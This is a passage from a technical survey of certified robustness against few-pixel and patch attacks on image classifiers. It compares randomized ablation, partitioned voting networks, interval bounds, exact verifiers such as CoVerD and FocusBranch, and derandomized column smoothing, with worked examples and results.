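|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.3% | 3 |
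| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 of 50,176 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 50,176 | 62.5% | 11 |

With more visible pixels, the base classifier makes fewer mistakes, but each copy is more likely to include a changed pixel. The best certificates come from an intermediate number of visible pixels, which lowers accuracy. Without the defense, the same kinds of network reach 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet.

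The ImageNet medians are low partly because the defense misclassifies so many photographs. Among those it classifies correctly, the median radius is 63 pixels with 500 visible, 33 with 1,000 and 16 with 2,000. Even a unanimous vote would give radii of only 69, 34 and 17. The vote is therefore already close to unanimous on most correctly classified photographs, and a better network could hardly increase the radius unless it could also classify images from fewer visible pixels.

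Δ is roughly 1 − e^(−kr/d), so it stays below 0.5 only while k × r is less than about 0.69 × d. To certify twice as many changed pixels (r), the defender therefore has to halve the number of visible pixels (k).

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They replaced pixel values with random ones instead of blanking pixels out. Their median radius was 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, against 8 and 16 for ablation. The ImageNet gap is wider than 1 against 16 because they counted the three colour values of a pixel separately, so their median certificate covers a change to only one colour value of one pixel.

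Random values do worse because the base classifier can't tell which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information each method keeps about the original image, using settings where both certify a single change with the same vote share. Assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely, an ablated copy keeps about 116,000 bits and a randomized copy about 51,000. The method of Lee and colleagues is also harder to compute than ablation, which needs only the formula for Δ. For images of ImageNet size, finding the vote share needed for one radius took about four days, although the result can be reused for any image and model.

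### The gap between certificates and attacks

Certificates of this kind can substantially understate robustness. Lee and colleagues checked every possible change of up to two pixels on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. The classifier withstood all of them on 92.6% of the images, but the certificate covered only 77.4%.

Such an exhaustive check is infeasible at larger radii, so the upper limit has to come from an attack. Levine and Feizi ran a gradient-free attack on 275 digits. In the median case, it had to change 31 pixels before their defense gave a wrong answer or abstained, compared with 9 for an undefended network that other researchers had tested. The median digit's true radius is therefore between 8 and 31 pixels.

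The upper end of that range may well fall, because few-pixel attacks are still improving. Sparse-RS, a widely used attack, tries random sets of pixels and keeps any change that helps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that a gradient-based attack outperformed Sparse-RS on three of five ImageNet models, by 9.8 percentage points on one of them, when both could change 50 pixels. A defender who tested only with Sparse-RS would have overestimated the robustness of those three models.

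The same caution applies to adversarial training, which provides no certificate. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that networks kept 61.2% to 65.5% accuracy under a combination of attacks that could change 20 pixels.

### Better estimates and top-three answers

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that, for a single predicted label, the same vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius than their formula gives. Beyond that radius, some base classifier would produce the same shares but lose its majority, or tie, after the attack. In practice, their radius was almost always the same as Levine and Feizi's.

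Better statistical bounds improved the results somewhat. The earlier method assumed that every vote not safely assigned to the winner might belong to a single rival. Bounding each label's share of the votes separately raised certified accuracy at five changed pixels from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet and from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10.

The gain was larger when the defense returned three labels and was certified only to include the correct one among them. An attacker then has to get three wrong labels ranked above the correct one, and has to divide the captured votes among them. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 69.2% at five changed pixels. Returning three labels might be useful for image search, but a car needs a single label to recognize a stop sign.

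Jia and colleagues also tried to certify few-pixel changes through an L2 ball. For five colour pixels, the ball needs a radius of √15, or about 3.9. At that distance, smoothing with Gaussian noise certified none of their 500 ImageNet test photographs when the model gave one answer, and 9.0% when it gave three.

### A separate network for each group of pixels

Random copies overlap, so one changed pixel can appear in many of them. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) instead divides the pixels into fixed, non-overlapping groups and trains a separate small network on each, so a changed pixel can affect only one vote.

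Computing the certificate takes only subtraction. Suppose 115 networks vote on an image, 70 for "cat" and 43 for "dog". Each changed pixel can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. After 13 changes "cat" still leads by 57 to 56, so the certified radius is at least 13. The method uses no sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

Certified accuracy was higher when each group was spread regularly across the image than when pixels were assigned at random, by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a regular spread wastes fewer of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd also added a second round, in which every network votes for one of the two leading labels. This uses the votes that had gone to other labels, and it raised the median radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. Ablation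 with the improved statistics reached a median radius of 10 on both.

At its largest median radius on CIFAR-10, the method had a clean accuracy of 62.4%. With settings that gave a median radius of 10 pixels, its clean accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 64.7% for ablation at the same median. It was also 743 times faster on CIFAR-10, because it runs 115 small networks once each, whereas ablation classifies 100,000 copies of the image. The guarantee also covers an attacker who has tampered with the same pixel positions throughout the training images, because each pixel still affects only one network.

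### Using where the images lie

All these methods vote over pieces of the image. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) starts instead from the fact that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. It proves that if any classifier resists few-pixel changes on most images, at least one class must be concentrated in a region of small volume. Conversely, if the classes occupy regions far enough apart, measured in changed pixels, a robust classifier exists.

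The classifier Box-NN represents each class by a collection of boxes. A box gives an allowed range of values for every pixel, and an image's distance from the box is the number of pixels outside their ranges. Box-NN assigns each image the label of the nearest box.

Changing one pixel can alter any of these distances by at most 1. Suppose an image is 3 pixels away from the nearest box, which is labelled "7", and 30 away from the nearest box with any other label. After 13 pixels are changed, the first distance is at most 16 and the second at least 17, so the answer is still "7". In general, the answer cannot change if the number of changed pixels is less than half the difference between the two distances.

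Box-NN reached a median radius of 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than Hammoudeh and Lowd's method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, it reached 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's method. It certifies more images than the voting methods at larger radii, but some settings of those methods certify more at small radii.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that good boxes are harder to learn on more complicated images. This is probably a serious obstacle for photographs of the physical world. The digits and clothes in these collections are centred on plain backgrounds, so a given pixel tends to have similar values across a class, but a stop sign can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and against any background.

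More recent work has not removed the limit on image size. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025), exact verifiers, which analyse one ordinary network without voting, handle three to five changed pixels on small images.

### When the label depends on a few details

Hiding most of an image works only if many different fragments of it reveal the label. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports a test in which they often did not, using about 100 captioned pictures from the Hateful Memes collection that a safety detector had correctly flagged as unsafe. In many of them, the offence comes from a particular detail of the picture combined with particular words.

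The test hid random parts of the picture and the caption independently. Even when much of both remained visible, the share of "unsafe" votes fell below the level needed for a certificate. If a label depends on three details and each appears in half of the copies, only one copy in eight shows all three. The paper's own method, which adds noise to the picture, did better because it leaves such combinations of details in place.

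Some road signs may pose a similar problem. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 differ only in part of one digit, and a copy that shows few pixels there gives the base classifier little information to tell them apart.

### A sticker leaves 33 visible pixels

To certify a prediction against the 32 by 32 sticker on a 224 by 224 photograph by randomized ablation, the defender has to choose k so that Δ is below 0.5 for r = 1,024 and d = 50,176. Δ is 0.494 with 33 visible pixels and 0.504 with 34, so no certificate is possible with more than 33.

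Each visible pixel has about a 2% chance of falling on the sticker. With 34 visible pixels, more than half of all copies include some part of the sticker, so an attacker can control a majority of the votes and decide the result.

So the base classifier can receive at most one pixel in 1,520, and at that limit it must correctly label more than 99.4% of the copies. Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier received 500 pixels, about fifteen times as many, and correctly labeled barely half of the photographs. The method therefore seems unable to produce a usable certificate for this sticker.

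The extensions barely change this limit. Jia and colleagues proved that no formula can certify more from the same votes. Their top-three certificate would allow Δ to approach 0.75, but that only raises the limit to 67 visible pixels. If the pixels are split into separate groups, a lead that survives 1,024 lost votes requires more than 2,000 networks, each receiving about 24 pixels.

Small images are easier to certify, because each pixel covers a larger part of the scene. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied the few-pixel certificate to a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, which covers 2.4% of the image. Certified accuracy was 13.3% with 25 visible pixels and zero with 50 or more, which follows from the formula. Hammoudeh and Lowd later tuned the number of visible pixels for this patch and got 28.2%, or 36.4% with the improved certificate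 of Jia and colleagues. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method reached 41.0%.

That is still well below the best dedicated patch defenses in their comparison, which certified up to 60.0%. But the accuracy those defenses certify depends on the patch's shape. For 24-pixel rectangles, BagCert, one of these defenses, certified between 43.1% and 60.2% depending on the proportions, while Hammoudeh and Lowd's method certified 41.6% for 24 pixels in any shape and any number of pieces. A few-pixel certificate may therefore be competitive on small images against long, thin marks or several small stickers.

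Scattered visible pixels are almost the worst choice against a single compact sticker, though, because each one could separately land on the sticker. If the same number of visible pixels formed one contiguous strip, far fewer copies would touch the sticker, but the defense would lose most of its protection against scattered changes.

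## Proving robustness by bounding what the network can compute

One way to prove robustness is to bound the effect of the attacker's possible changes on each layer of the network in turn, and show that the correct label's score stays above every other score. The first patch certificates used this approach. Voting defenses instead treat the base classifier as a black box.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

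The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value. Take an image with only two pixels, a left one of 0.8 and a right one of 0.4, and a network with two neurons:

first = max(0, left + right)

second = max(0, left − right)

lead = first − second + 0.1

The lead is the correct label's score minus the score of the only other label. On the unaltered image it is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the answer is correct. Now let a patch cover one of the pixels, which can then take any value from 0 to 1:

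| Patch covers | First neuron | Second neuron | Lead guaranteed by the intervals | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pixel | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left pixel | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The intervals prove that a patch on the right pixel can't change the answer. They don't prove this for the left pixel, although no patch there would succeed either. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the left pixel. The guaranteed lead therefore combines the first neuron's lowest value, which requires a black left pixel, with the second neuron's highest value, which requires a white one. This kind of error can leave a robust image uncertified, but it can't produce a false certificate.

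The same calculation works for a whole layer that computes Wx + b. If the inputs have midpoints c and half-widths h, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The step max(0, ·) applies to both ends of each interval. Bounding a network therefore takes about as much computation as running it twice.

### The first patch certificates

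Chiang and colleagues applied this method to patches. For one patch position, every pixel inside the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its exact value. Passing these intervals through the network gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each wrong label. The image is certified only if all these bounds are positive at every patch position. A 5 by 5 patch can sit in 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, so certifying one image requires 784 sets of bounds.

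The intervals of an ordinary network are usually too wide for this to work, so Chiang and colleagues trained networks to have narrow ones. They replaced the scores in the usual training objective with the guaranteed leads. Because this kind of training is unstable, they started with zero-width intervals and widened them gradually.

Computing the bounds for every patch position in every training image was slow. On small networks for CIFAR-10, training on all positions of a 5 by 5 patch took about 46 GPU-hours and gave a certified accuracy of 22.0%. Training on ten random positions per image took less than one hour and gave 18.6%. Using a second network to predict the most dangerous positions helped only slightly.

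The time saved made it practical to train a larger network. Training it on all patch positions would have taken about 15 days, but training on 20 random positions took 15 hours. The network reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy. Sampling during training doesn't weaken these certificates, because the final check still covers every position. On MNIST, the best certified accuracy was 91.6% for a 2 by 2 patch and 62.0% for a 5 by 5 patch.

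The low CIFAR-10 numbers seem to come mostly from the networks rather than from loose bounds. When Chiang and colleagues attacked networks with a certified accuracy of 24.9%, accuracy fell only to 29.1%, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most about four points above the certified figure. Training for narrow intervals severely limits what a network can learn. With ordinary training, the large network reaches about 89% accuracy on unaltered images, nearly twice what it reaches with certified training.

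They also computed certificates for shapes that the networks had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, the large network's certified accuracy was 29.0% for a 25-pixel line and 25.1% for the worst rectangle, compared with 30.3% for the square. They call this transfer surprisingly good, but on MNIST the line reduced certified accuracy from 59.7% to 32.4%.

Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, and Xiang and colleagues likewise cite the amount of computation its training takes. Each of the 37,249 positions for a 32 by 32 sticker would need its own pass through a much larger network. The slack from the two-neuron example can also arise at every layer, so a deep network's intervals would probably be too wide to prove anything.

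### One bound for all choices of pixels

Interval propagation fails at the first step for scattered changes. Any pixel might have changed, so every pixel gets the interval from 0 to 1, and together those intervals allow every possible image.

Chiang and colleagues avoided this by applying the limit on changed pixels in the first layer. No pixel value can move by more than 1, so an attacker who changes k pixels can move a first-layer neuron by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring signs. Ordinary interval propagation then carries these bounds through the remaining layers, and a single pass covers every choice of k pixels.

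This worked very well on MNIST. With 10 changed pixels, certified accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 29.2% for randomized ablation. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than randomized ablation, with certified accuracy of 25.6% against 45.0%, and clean accuracy was only 37.0%.

These networks had one hidden layer and were fully connected, meaning that each hidden neuron receives every pixel. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for photographs, did worse. On MNIST with four changed pixels, their certified accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 90.8% for the fully connected networks. A convolutional neuron in the first layer receives only a small window of the image, so a few changed pixels can dominate its input. The bound assumes that this happens in every window at once.

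### Exact answers for an ordinary network

Both kinds of certificate described so far require a special network or a vote. An exact verifier works on an ordinary, unmodified network. Given enough time, it either proves that no allowed change to a given image alters the network's answer or finds a change that does.

Verifying a network may take a long time, even for simple changes to the image. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, studied rectangles that cover part of an image, including rectangles placed between pixel positions. They proved that verification is NP-complete even when the whole rectangle has a single colour, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool adds a few layers in front of the network to represent the rectangle's position, size and colour, then passes the combined network to an existing solver. They tested it on six small, fully connected networks.

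A rectangular patch has few possible positions, so the difficulty of certifying against it comes mainly from the network. When the attacker can change scattered pixels, the perturbation set also adds difficulty. If the attacker may change t of v pixels, each choice of t pixels gives a flat, t-dimensional piece of the space of images, in which those pixels vary freely and the others stay fixed. The L0 ball is the union of all C(v, t) pieces. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, there are 1.6 × 10^10 pieces for four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 for five and 3.2 × 10^14 for six.

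This union is also not convex, so the average of two allowed images may not be allowed. If the attacker can change one pixel, turning pixel A white is allowed, and so is turning pixel B white, but the average of those two images changes both pixels. Fast verifiers use linear bounds, which are the same for a set and its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it.

### Covering every subset with larger blocks

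If a network's prediction stays the same however 30 particular pixels change, it also stays the same when any four of those 30 change. One check on a larger block of pixels can therefore replace thousands of checks on small subsets. Such checks certify the image against changes to any t pixels as long as every set of t pixels lies inside at least one checked block.

The smallest interesting case has seven pixels, of which the attacker may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks contain all of them:

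123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345, 367

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, built the verifier CoVerD on this idea, which they took from an earlier tool called Calzone. CoVerD works in five steps:

1. Test random blocks of many sizes to estimate how often a fast, bound-based verifier succeeds on them and how long it takes.
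2. Choose the set of blocks with the shortest predicted total time.
3. Run the fast verifier on each block, with all the block's pixels free to vary.
4. If it fails on a block, split that block into smaller ones that still contain all its subsets of t pixels.
5. If it fails on a block of only t pixels, use a slower exact solver.

Larger blocks require fewer checks, but the fast verifier fails on more of them. For one MNIST digit and four changed pixels, CoVerD could choose 137,561 blocks with an average of 41 pixels or 292,561 blocks with an average of 34. The fast verifier succeeded on about 66% of blocks with 41 pixels and 94% of blocks with 34, so CoVerD chose the smaller blocks. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs and never needed the exact solver. It used 659,326 checks to cover all 16 billion four-pixel subsets.

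Good coverings are hard to find, and the best-known constructions exist only for certain numbers of points. CoVerD's main new idea is to start from a covering with far more points than the image has pixels. For this digit, it used a geometric design with 292,561 points and equally many blocks, each containing 12,720 points. CoVerD picked a random point for each of the 784 pixels and deleted the rest, which left an average of 784 × 12,720 / 292,561, or about 34, pixels per block. Every subset of the remaining points that was covered before the deletion is still covered. The resulting blocks vary in size, but CoVerD can calculate the mean and variance of their sizes in advance from a formula, so it can compare many coverings without building them.

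On images that turned out to be robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It proved robustness to six changed pixels for some digits within 42 minutes. Proofs were far harder on CIFAR-10, where three changed pixels took an average of 5.8 million fast checks, compared with about 10,000 for a similarly designed network on MNIST.

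### The convex hull of the L0 ball

CoVerD's fast verifier let all the pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) corrected for this in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* by computing the convex hull of the L0 ball.

For a grey image x and an altered image y, let δᵢ be the distance that pixel i has moved, as a fraction of the furthest it could move in that direction. A pixel that goes from 0.3 to 0.65 has covered half the distance to white, so δᵢ = 0.5. The convex hull consists of all images y that satisfy two conditions:

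every yᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δᵥ ≤ t.

The first condition describes a box, and the second describes a stretched L1 ball, which limits the sum of all changes. In a colour image, δᵢ is the largest of the fractions for the pixel's three colour values. If t is 2, the hull contains images with two pixels changed completely, but also images with four pixels changed halfway or all 784 changed very slightly.

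The proof has two directions. For the first, an image in the L0 ball has at most t fractions above zero, and none exceeds 1, so it satisfies both conditions. The set they define is convex, so it also contains the ball's convex hull.

For the other direction, it is enough to check the set's corners, because a closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its corners. At a corner, no pixel can be partway to its limit. If two pixels were partway, one could move slightly further while the other moved slightly back, or the reverse, so the point would lie midway between two others in the set and would not be a corner. If only one pixel were partway, the sum would not be a whole number, so it would be below t and that pixel could move slightly either way, which again means the point would not be a corner. Every changed pixel at a corner has therefore moved all the way to 0 or 1, and there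 are at most t of them, so every corner lies in the L0 ball.

A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner of the set of allowed inputs, so changing t pixels can lower it by at most the sum of the t largest decreases that individual pixels could cause alone. Chiang and colleagues used a similar sum in their first layer, but the new version also handles colour and other ranges of pixel values.

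In one of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's examples, a small network has three inputs that range from −1 to 1, and the attacker may change two of them. A neuron has the value 3.95 on the original input, and changes to the three inputs could lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Subtracting all three decreases gives a lower bound of −12, while subtracting only the two largest, since the attacker can change only two inputs, gives −10.6. Applying the tighter bound throughout the network proves that the output stays above zero, which the looser bound is not enough to prove.

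The box matters even for large images, where the stretched L1 ball alone has almost the same volume as the hull. Without the box, a single input could use up the whole budget, and the bound would be t times the largest decrease, or −19.15 in the example.

Even the tight bound is rarely enough on its own. When any one pixel in the image could change, it verified 94 of 97 robust digits on a fully connected network, but none of 94 on a large convolutional network for the same digits and none of 61 on CIFAR-10. It is more useful inside CoVerD, where it verifies larger blocks and made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on the hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

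### Splitting on the changed pixels

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. If the attacker may change five pixels and the bound for the whole L0 ball fails, FocusBranch can split the ball into 784 cases, one for each pixel. In each case, that pixel may change, along with at most four others. If the bound succeeds for a case, the network is proven robust to every combination that includes that pixel.

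The method next checks only pairs in which both pixels are unresolved, then moves on to triples, and so on. If 700 of the 784 single-pixel cases succeed, only 3,486 of the 306,936 possible pairs need checking. A group of five pixels that still fails goes to an exact solver.

In general, each case consists of a focus set and a number l, and at most t − l of the changed pixels may lie outside the focus set. If the focus set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds one pixel in every possible way, as above. If it has more than l, FocusBranch splits it into smaller overlapping sets, as CoVerD does. FocusBranch first tests sample cases to predict which value of l to start with.

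Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks and left out images that other tools had already attacked successfully. They used four GPUs and allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. The table shows how many of the remaining images FocusBranch verified on six of the networks and the average time per successful proof.

| Network | Neurons | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
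| MNIST, fully connected, trained against few-pixel changes | 384 | 89 of 89, under 0.1 s | 70 of 73, 5 s | 49 of 61, 54 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 91 of 91, 5 s | 47 of 68, 192 s | 13 of 59, 401 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 84 of 84, 9 s | 67 of 67, 49 s | 55 of 62, 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 68 of 68, 17 s | 32 of 54, 305 s | 4 of 47, 602 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 8 of 9, 793 s | not tested | not tested |
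| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 4 of 5, 302 s | not tested | not tested |

Across all the networks tested at each budget, FocusBranch verified 99.8% of these images against changes to three pixels, 98.8% against four, 86.6% against five and 57% against six. For five pixels, it verified 641 of 740 images, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the convex-hull bound and 100 for the original CoVerD.

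The new branching rule explains only part of this lead. FocusBranch also checks many cases at once on each GPU, which the version of CoVerD with the convex-hull bound can't do. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always started with l = t, where it splits cases the same way CoVerD does, so most of the gain there probably came from the parallel checks. The rule mattered more on fully connected networks, but five of the six had been trained to resist few-pixel changes, which makes proofs easier.

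Deng and colleagues also found that an established verification library reported some images as robust even though other tools had found successful attacks on them. The library's mathematics was sound, but its code was written for pixel values between 0 and 1, while some of the networks used rescaled values.

### Six pixels and a thousand

As of the end of 2026, exact verification of ordinary networks can handle about six changed pixels on 28 by 28 grey images and three on 32 by 32 colour images from CIFAR-10. The networks have between a few thousand and about 35,000 neurons. The CIFAR-10 result comes from only ten images. The network misclassified one, four had known attacks that changed at most three pixels, and FocusBranch verified four of the other five.

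The 32 by 32 sticker changes up to 1,024 pixels. Even in a smaller MNIST image, a sticker that covers 2% of the picture has 16 pixels. There are about 10^33 ways to choose 16 pixels from that image, compared with 3 × 10^14 ways to choose six, and faster computers alone won't make up the difference.

A sticker's pixels are all next to each other, though, so a 5 by 5 patch has only 576 possible positions on an MNIST image. In the CoVerD example, a check on 34 scattered pixels took about 16 milliseconds and usually succeeded. At that speed, checking all 576 positions might take around ten seconds. But 25 neighbouring pixels can hide a whole stroke of a digit, so checks on patches would probably fail more often.

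Even this shortcut doesn't extend to photographs, where each of the 37,249 sticker positions would leave 1,024 colour pixels free to vary. CoVerD limits blocks to 200 pixels because, even on small greyscale images, its fast verifier almost never succeeds on larger blocks.

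## Derandomized smoothing and voting over small views

Voting defenses work even for networks far too large to verify, but randomized ablation failed against the sticker because the pixels it left visible were scattered. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8 by 8 image and a 3 by 3 patch. Part of the patch appears in 46% of the possible copies when four separate pixels stay visible, but in only 25% when the four pixels form a 2 by 2 block.

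Derandomized smoothing, a patch defense, shows the base classifier one view of the image at a time. Each view keeps a single square block or a single full-height column and ablates everything else. The defense classifies the view at every possible position and returns the label with the most votes.

### Counting the views that a patch can touch

Take an image eight pixels wide, a patch that covers pixel columns 4 and 5, and views three pixels wide. A view that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so there is one view for each starting position:

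```
pixel column         1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
patch                . . . P P . . .

view from column 1   v v v . . . . .
view from column 2   . v v v . . . .   touches the patch
view from column 3   . . v v v . . .   touches the patch
view from column 4   . . . v v v . .   touches the patch
view from column 5   . . . . v v v .   touches the patch
view from column 6   . . . . . v v v
view from column 7   v . . . . . v v
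view from column 8   v v . . . . . v
```

Four of the eight views include part of the patch. In general, a view of width s that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1, and a patch of width m that starts at column i covers columns i to i + m − 1. They overlap exactly when x lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 positions, so the number of views that a patch can touch is

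Δ = m + s − 1 for columns of width s.

A block of side s has to overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically. There are m + s − 1 suitable positions in each direction, which gives

Δ = (m + s − 1)² for blocks of side s.

The formula for columns doesn't depend on the patch's height, so a certificate against a 32 by 32 patch also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. It doesn't cover a horizontal strip across the whole image, however thin, because that strip touches every column.

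The theorem follows from the same argument as for randomized ablation. Only the votes of touched views can change, and each can narrow the lead by at most two votes. So if a label leads every other label by more than 2Δ votes on the original image, it still wins after any attack with the patch.

A lead of exactly 2Δ could end in a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so that lead is enough if the winner comes before the rival.

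### Fifty columns out of 224

For the 32 by 32 sticker on a photograph 224 pixels wide, columns of width 19 give Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. The attacker can control at most 50 of the 224 votes, and the winning label needs a lead of 100. If all votes go to two labels, a 162 to 62 split gives exactly that lead. After the attacker moves 50 votes, both labels have 112, so 162 votes are enough if the winner also wins ties, and 163 are enough however ties are broken.

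The winning label needs fewer votes when the other votes are split among many labels. Suppose it has 140 votes, the runner-up has 30, and the other 54 are scattered over many labels. The attacker can bring the winner down to 90 and the runner-up up to 80, so the prediction stays the same.

Each of these columns contains 4,256 pixels, about 130 times the 33 that randomized ablation could keep, but overlaps the sticker less than half as often.

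A photograph of this size has only 224 column positions, or 50,176 block positions, so the defense can classify every view and count every vote. The method is called "derandomized" because it doesn't use the random copies that earlier smoothing methods relied on. This also removes the small chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate.

Exact counting also certifies more images. Levine and Feizi ran the same column vote with random samples and the usual statistical bounds, and certified at most 50.4% of their CIFAR-10 validation images against a 5 by 5 patch. Counting all the votes raised this to 57.4% and took 32 runs of the base classifier per image, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for randomized ablation.

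With exact counts, the base classifier can also abstain. Levine and Feizi let it vote for every label whose score passes a threshold, so it may vote for none, one or several. The theorem still holds, because a view adds at most one vote to each label. The threshold made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many columns of an MNIST image are completely black, and a classifier that must always answer casts arbitrary votes on them.

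The method certified 57.6% of separate CIFAR-10 test images against the 5 by 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Chiang and colleagues had certified 30.3% with interval bounds, a little over half as many, and their training took about 15 GPU-hours instead of 2.5. On MNIST, the column vote certified 52.4%, while interval bounds had certified about 60%. The method was the first of these patch certificates to work on ImageNet, but it certified only 13.9% of images against a 42 by 42 patch, and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

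Faint changes to the whole image alter every view. When Levine and Feizi tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, the defended model did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

### Why columns beat blocks

On CIFAR-10, columns of width 4 gave higher certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch than blocks of side 12 (57.4% compared with 56.1%), even though blocks match the shape of the patch. Blocks gave higher clean accuracy, 86.4% compared with 83.7%. Both methods used one vote per view, and the two view sizes are closely matched. The patch touches a quarter of the views in each case, 8 of the 32 columns and 256 of the 1,024 blocks, and a block shows 144 pixels while a column shows 128.

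The gap was wider on MNIST, where the best columns certified 53.2% of the validation images and the best blocks 44.0%. Those blocks showed slightly more pixels than the columns, and the patch touched a smaller share of the blocks, but Levine and Feizi found that the base classifier was much more accurate on columns. This is likely because a column spans the full height of the image and so crosses the object at many positions, while a block can easily land in an empty corner. Uninformative views don't add to the large vote lead that a certificate needs.

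Blocks are also slow. On one GPU, certifying 5,000 CIFAR-10 images took 31 seconds with columns and 851 seconds with blocks.

The result holds for photographs too. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried many block sizes on ImageNet. On their largest transformer, certified accuracy was up to five percentage points lower with blocks than with columns. One of the best block sizes was 75 pixels, and a 32 by 32 sticker touches 22.4% of blocks that size, almost the same share as for columns 19 pixels wide.

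Other shapes have done no better than columns. Rows gave 45.3% certified accuracy on MNIST, about eight points less than columns. Using two separate columns per view did worse than using one, because either column can touch the patch. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie considered hiding a large sliding square and showing everything outside it. With a hidden square about 200 pixels wide, the visible part is a cross made of a narrow row and a narrow column. A 32 by 32 sticker touches more than 40% of these views, so the winning class would need nearly all the votes to be certified.

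### The same vote inside one network

Classifying 224 separate views is slow, but a convolutional network can produce many local votes in a single run. It computes a grid of features from the image and averages them to get its answer. Each feature has a receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, so a feature with a small receptive field works much like a view.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet-50, a standard network whose receptive fields on ImageNet measure 483 by 483 pixels, making them more than twice as wide as the image. A small patch therefore lies inside the receptive field of most features. When the researchers attacked photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels, the share of features that individually pointed to a wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs. The patch also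 created a few extremely large feature values, which dominated the average.

A safer network needs small receptive fields and a safer way of combining the features. The first requirement limits how many features the patch can corrupt. Suppose each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start t pixels apart. If fields started at every pixel, a patch of width m would touch m + r − 1 of them in each direction, by the same count as for columns. Only every t-th field exists, so the number is at most

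⌈(m + r − 1) / t⌉ in each direction,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 32 by 32 sticker touches at most 6 in each direction, or 36 altogether. A 224 by 224 image has room for 26 by 26 such fields, so the sticker can corrupt about 5% of the features.

Small receptive fields reduce accuracy, but a network with 17 by 17 pixel fields can still match the top-five accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012.

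The defenses differ mainly in how they combine the features. Clipped BagNet limits each feature's value before averaging, so a corrupted feature can't outweigh dozens of intact ones. BagCert trains the network directly for a large certified margin. PatchGuard looks for a compact group of features with unusually strong evidence for one label and masks that group. An attacker therefore has to keep the patch's feature values modest to avoid the mask, which leaves the patch with too little influence on the result.

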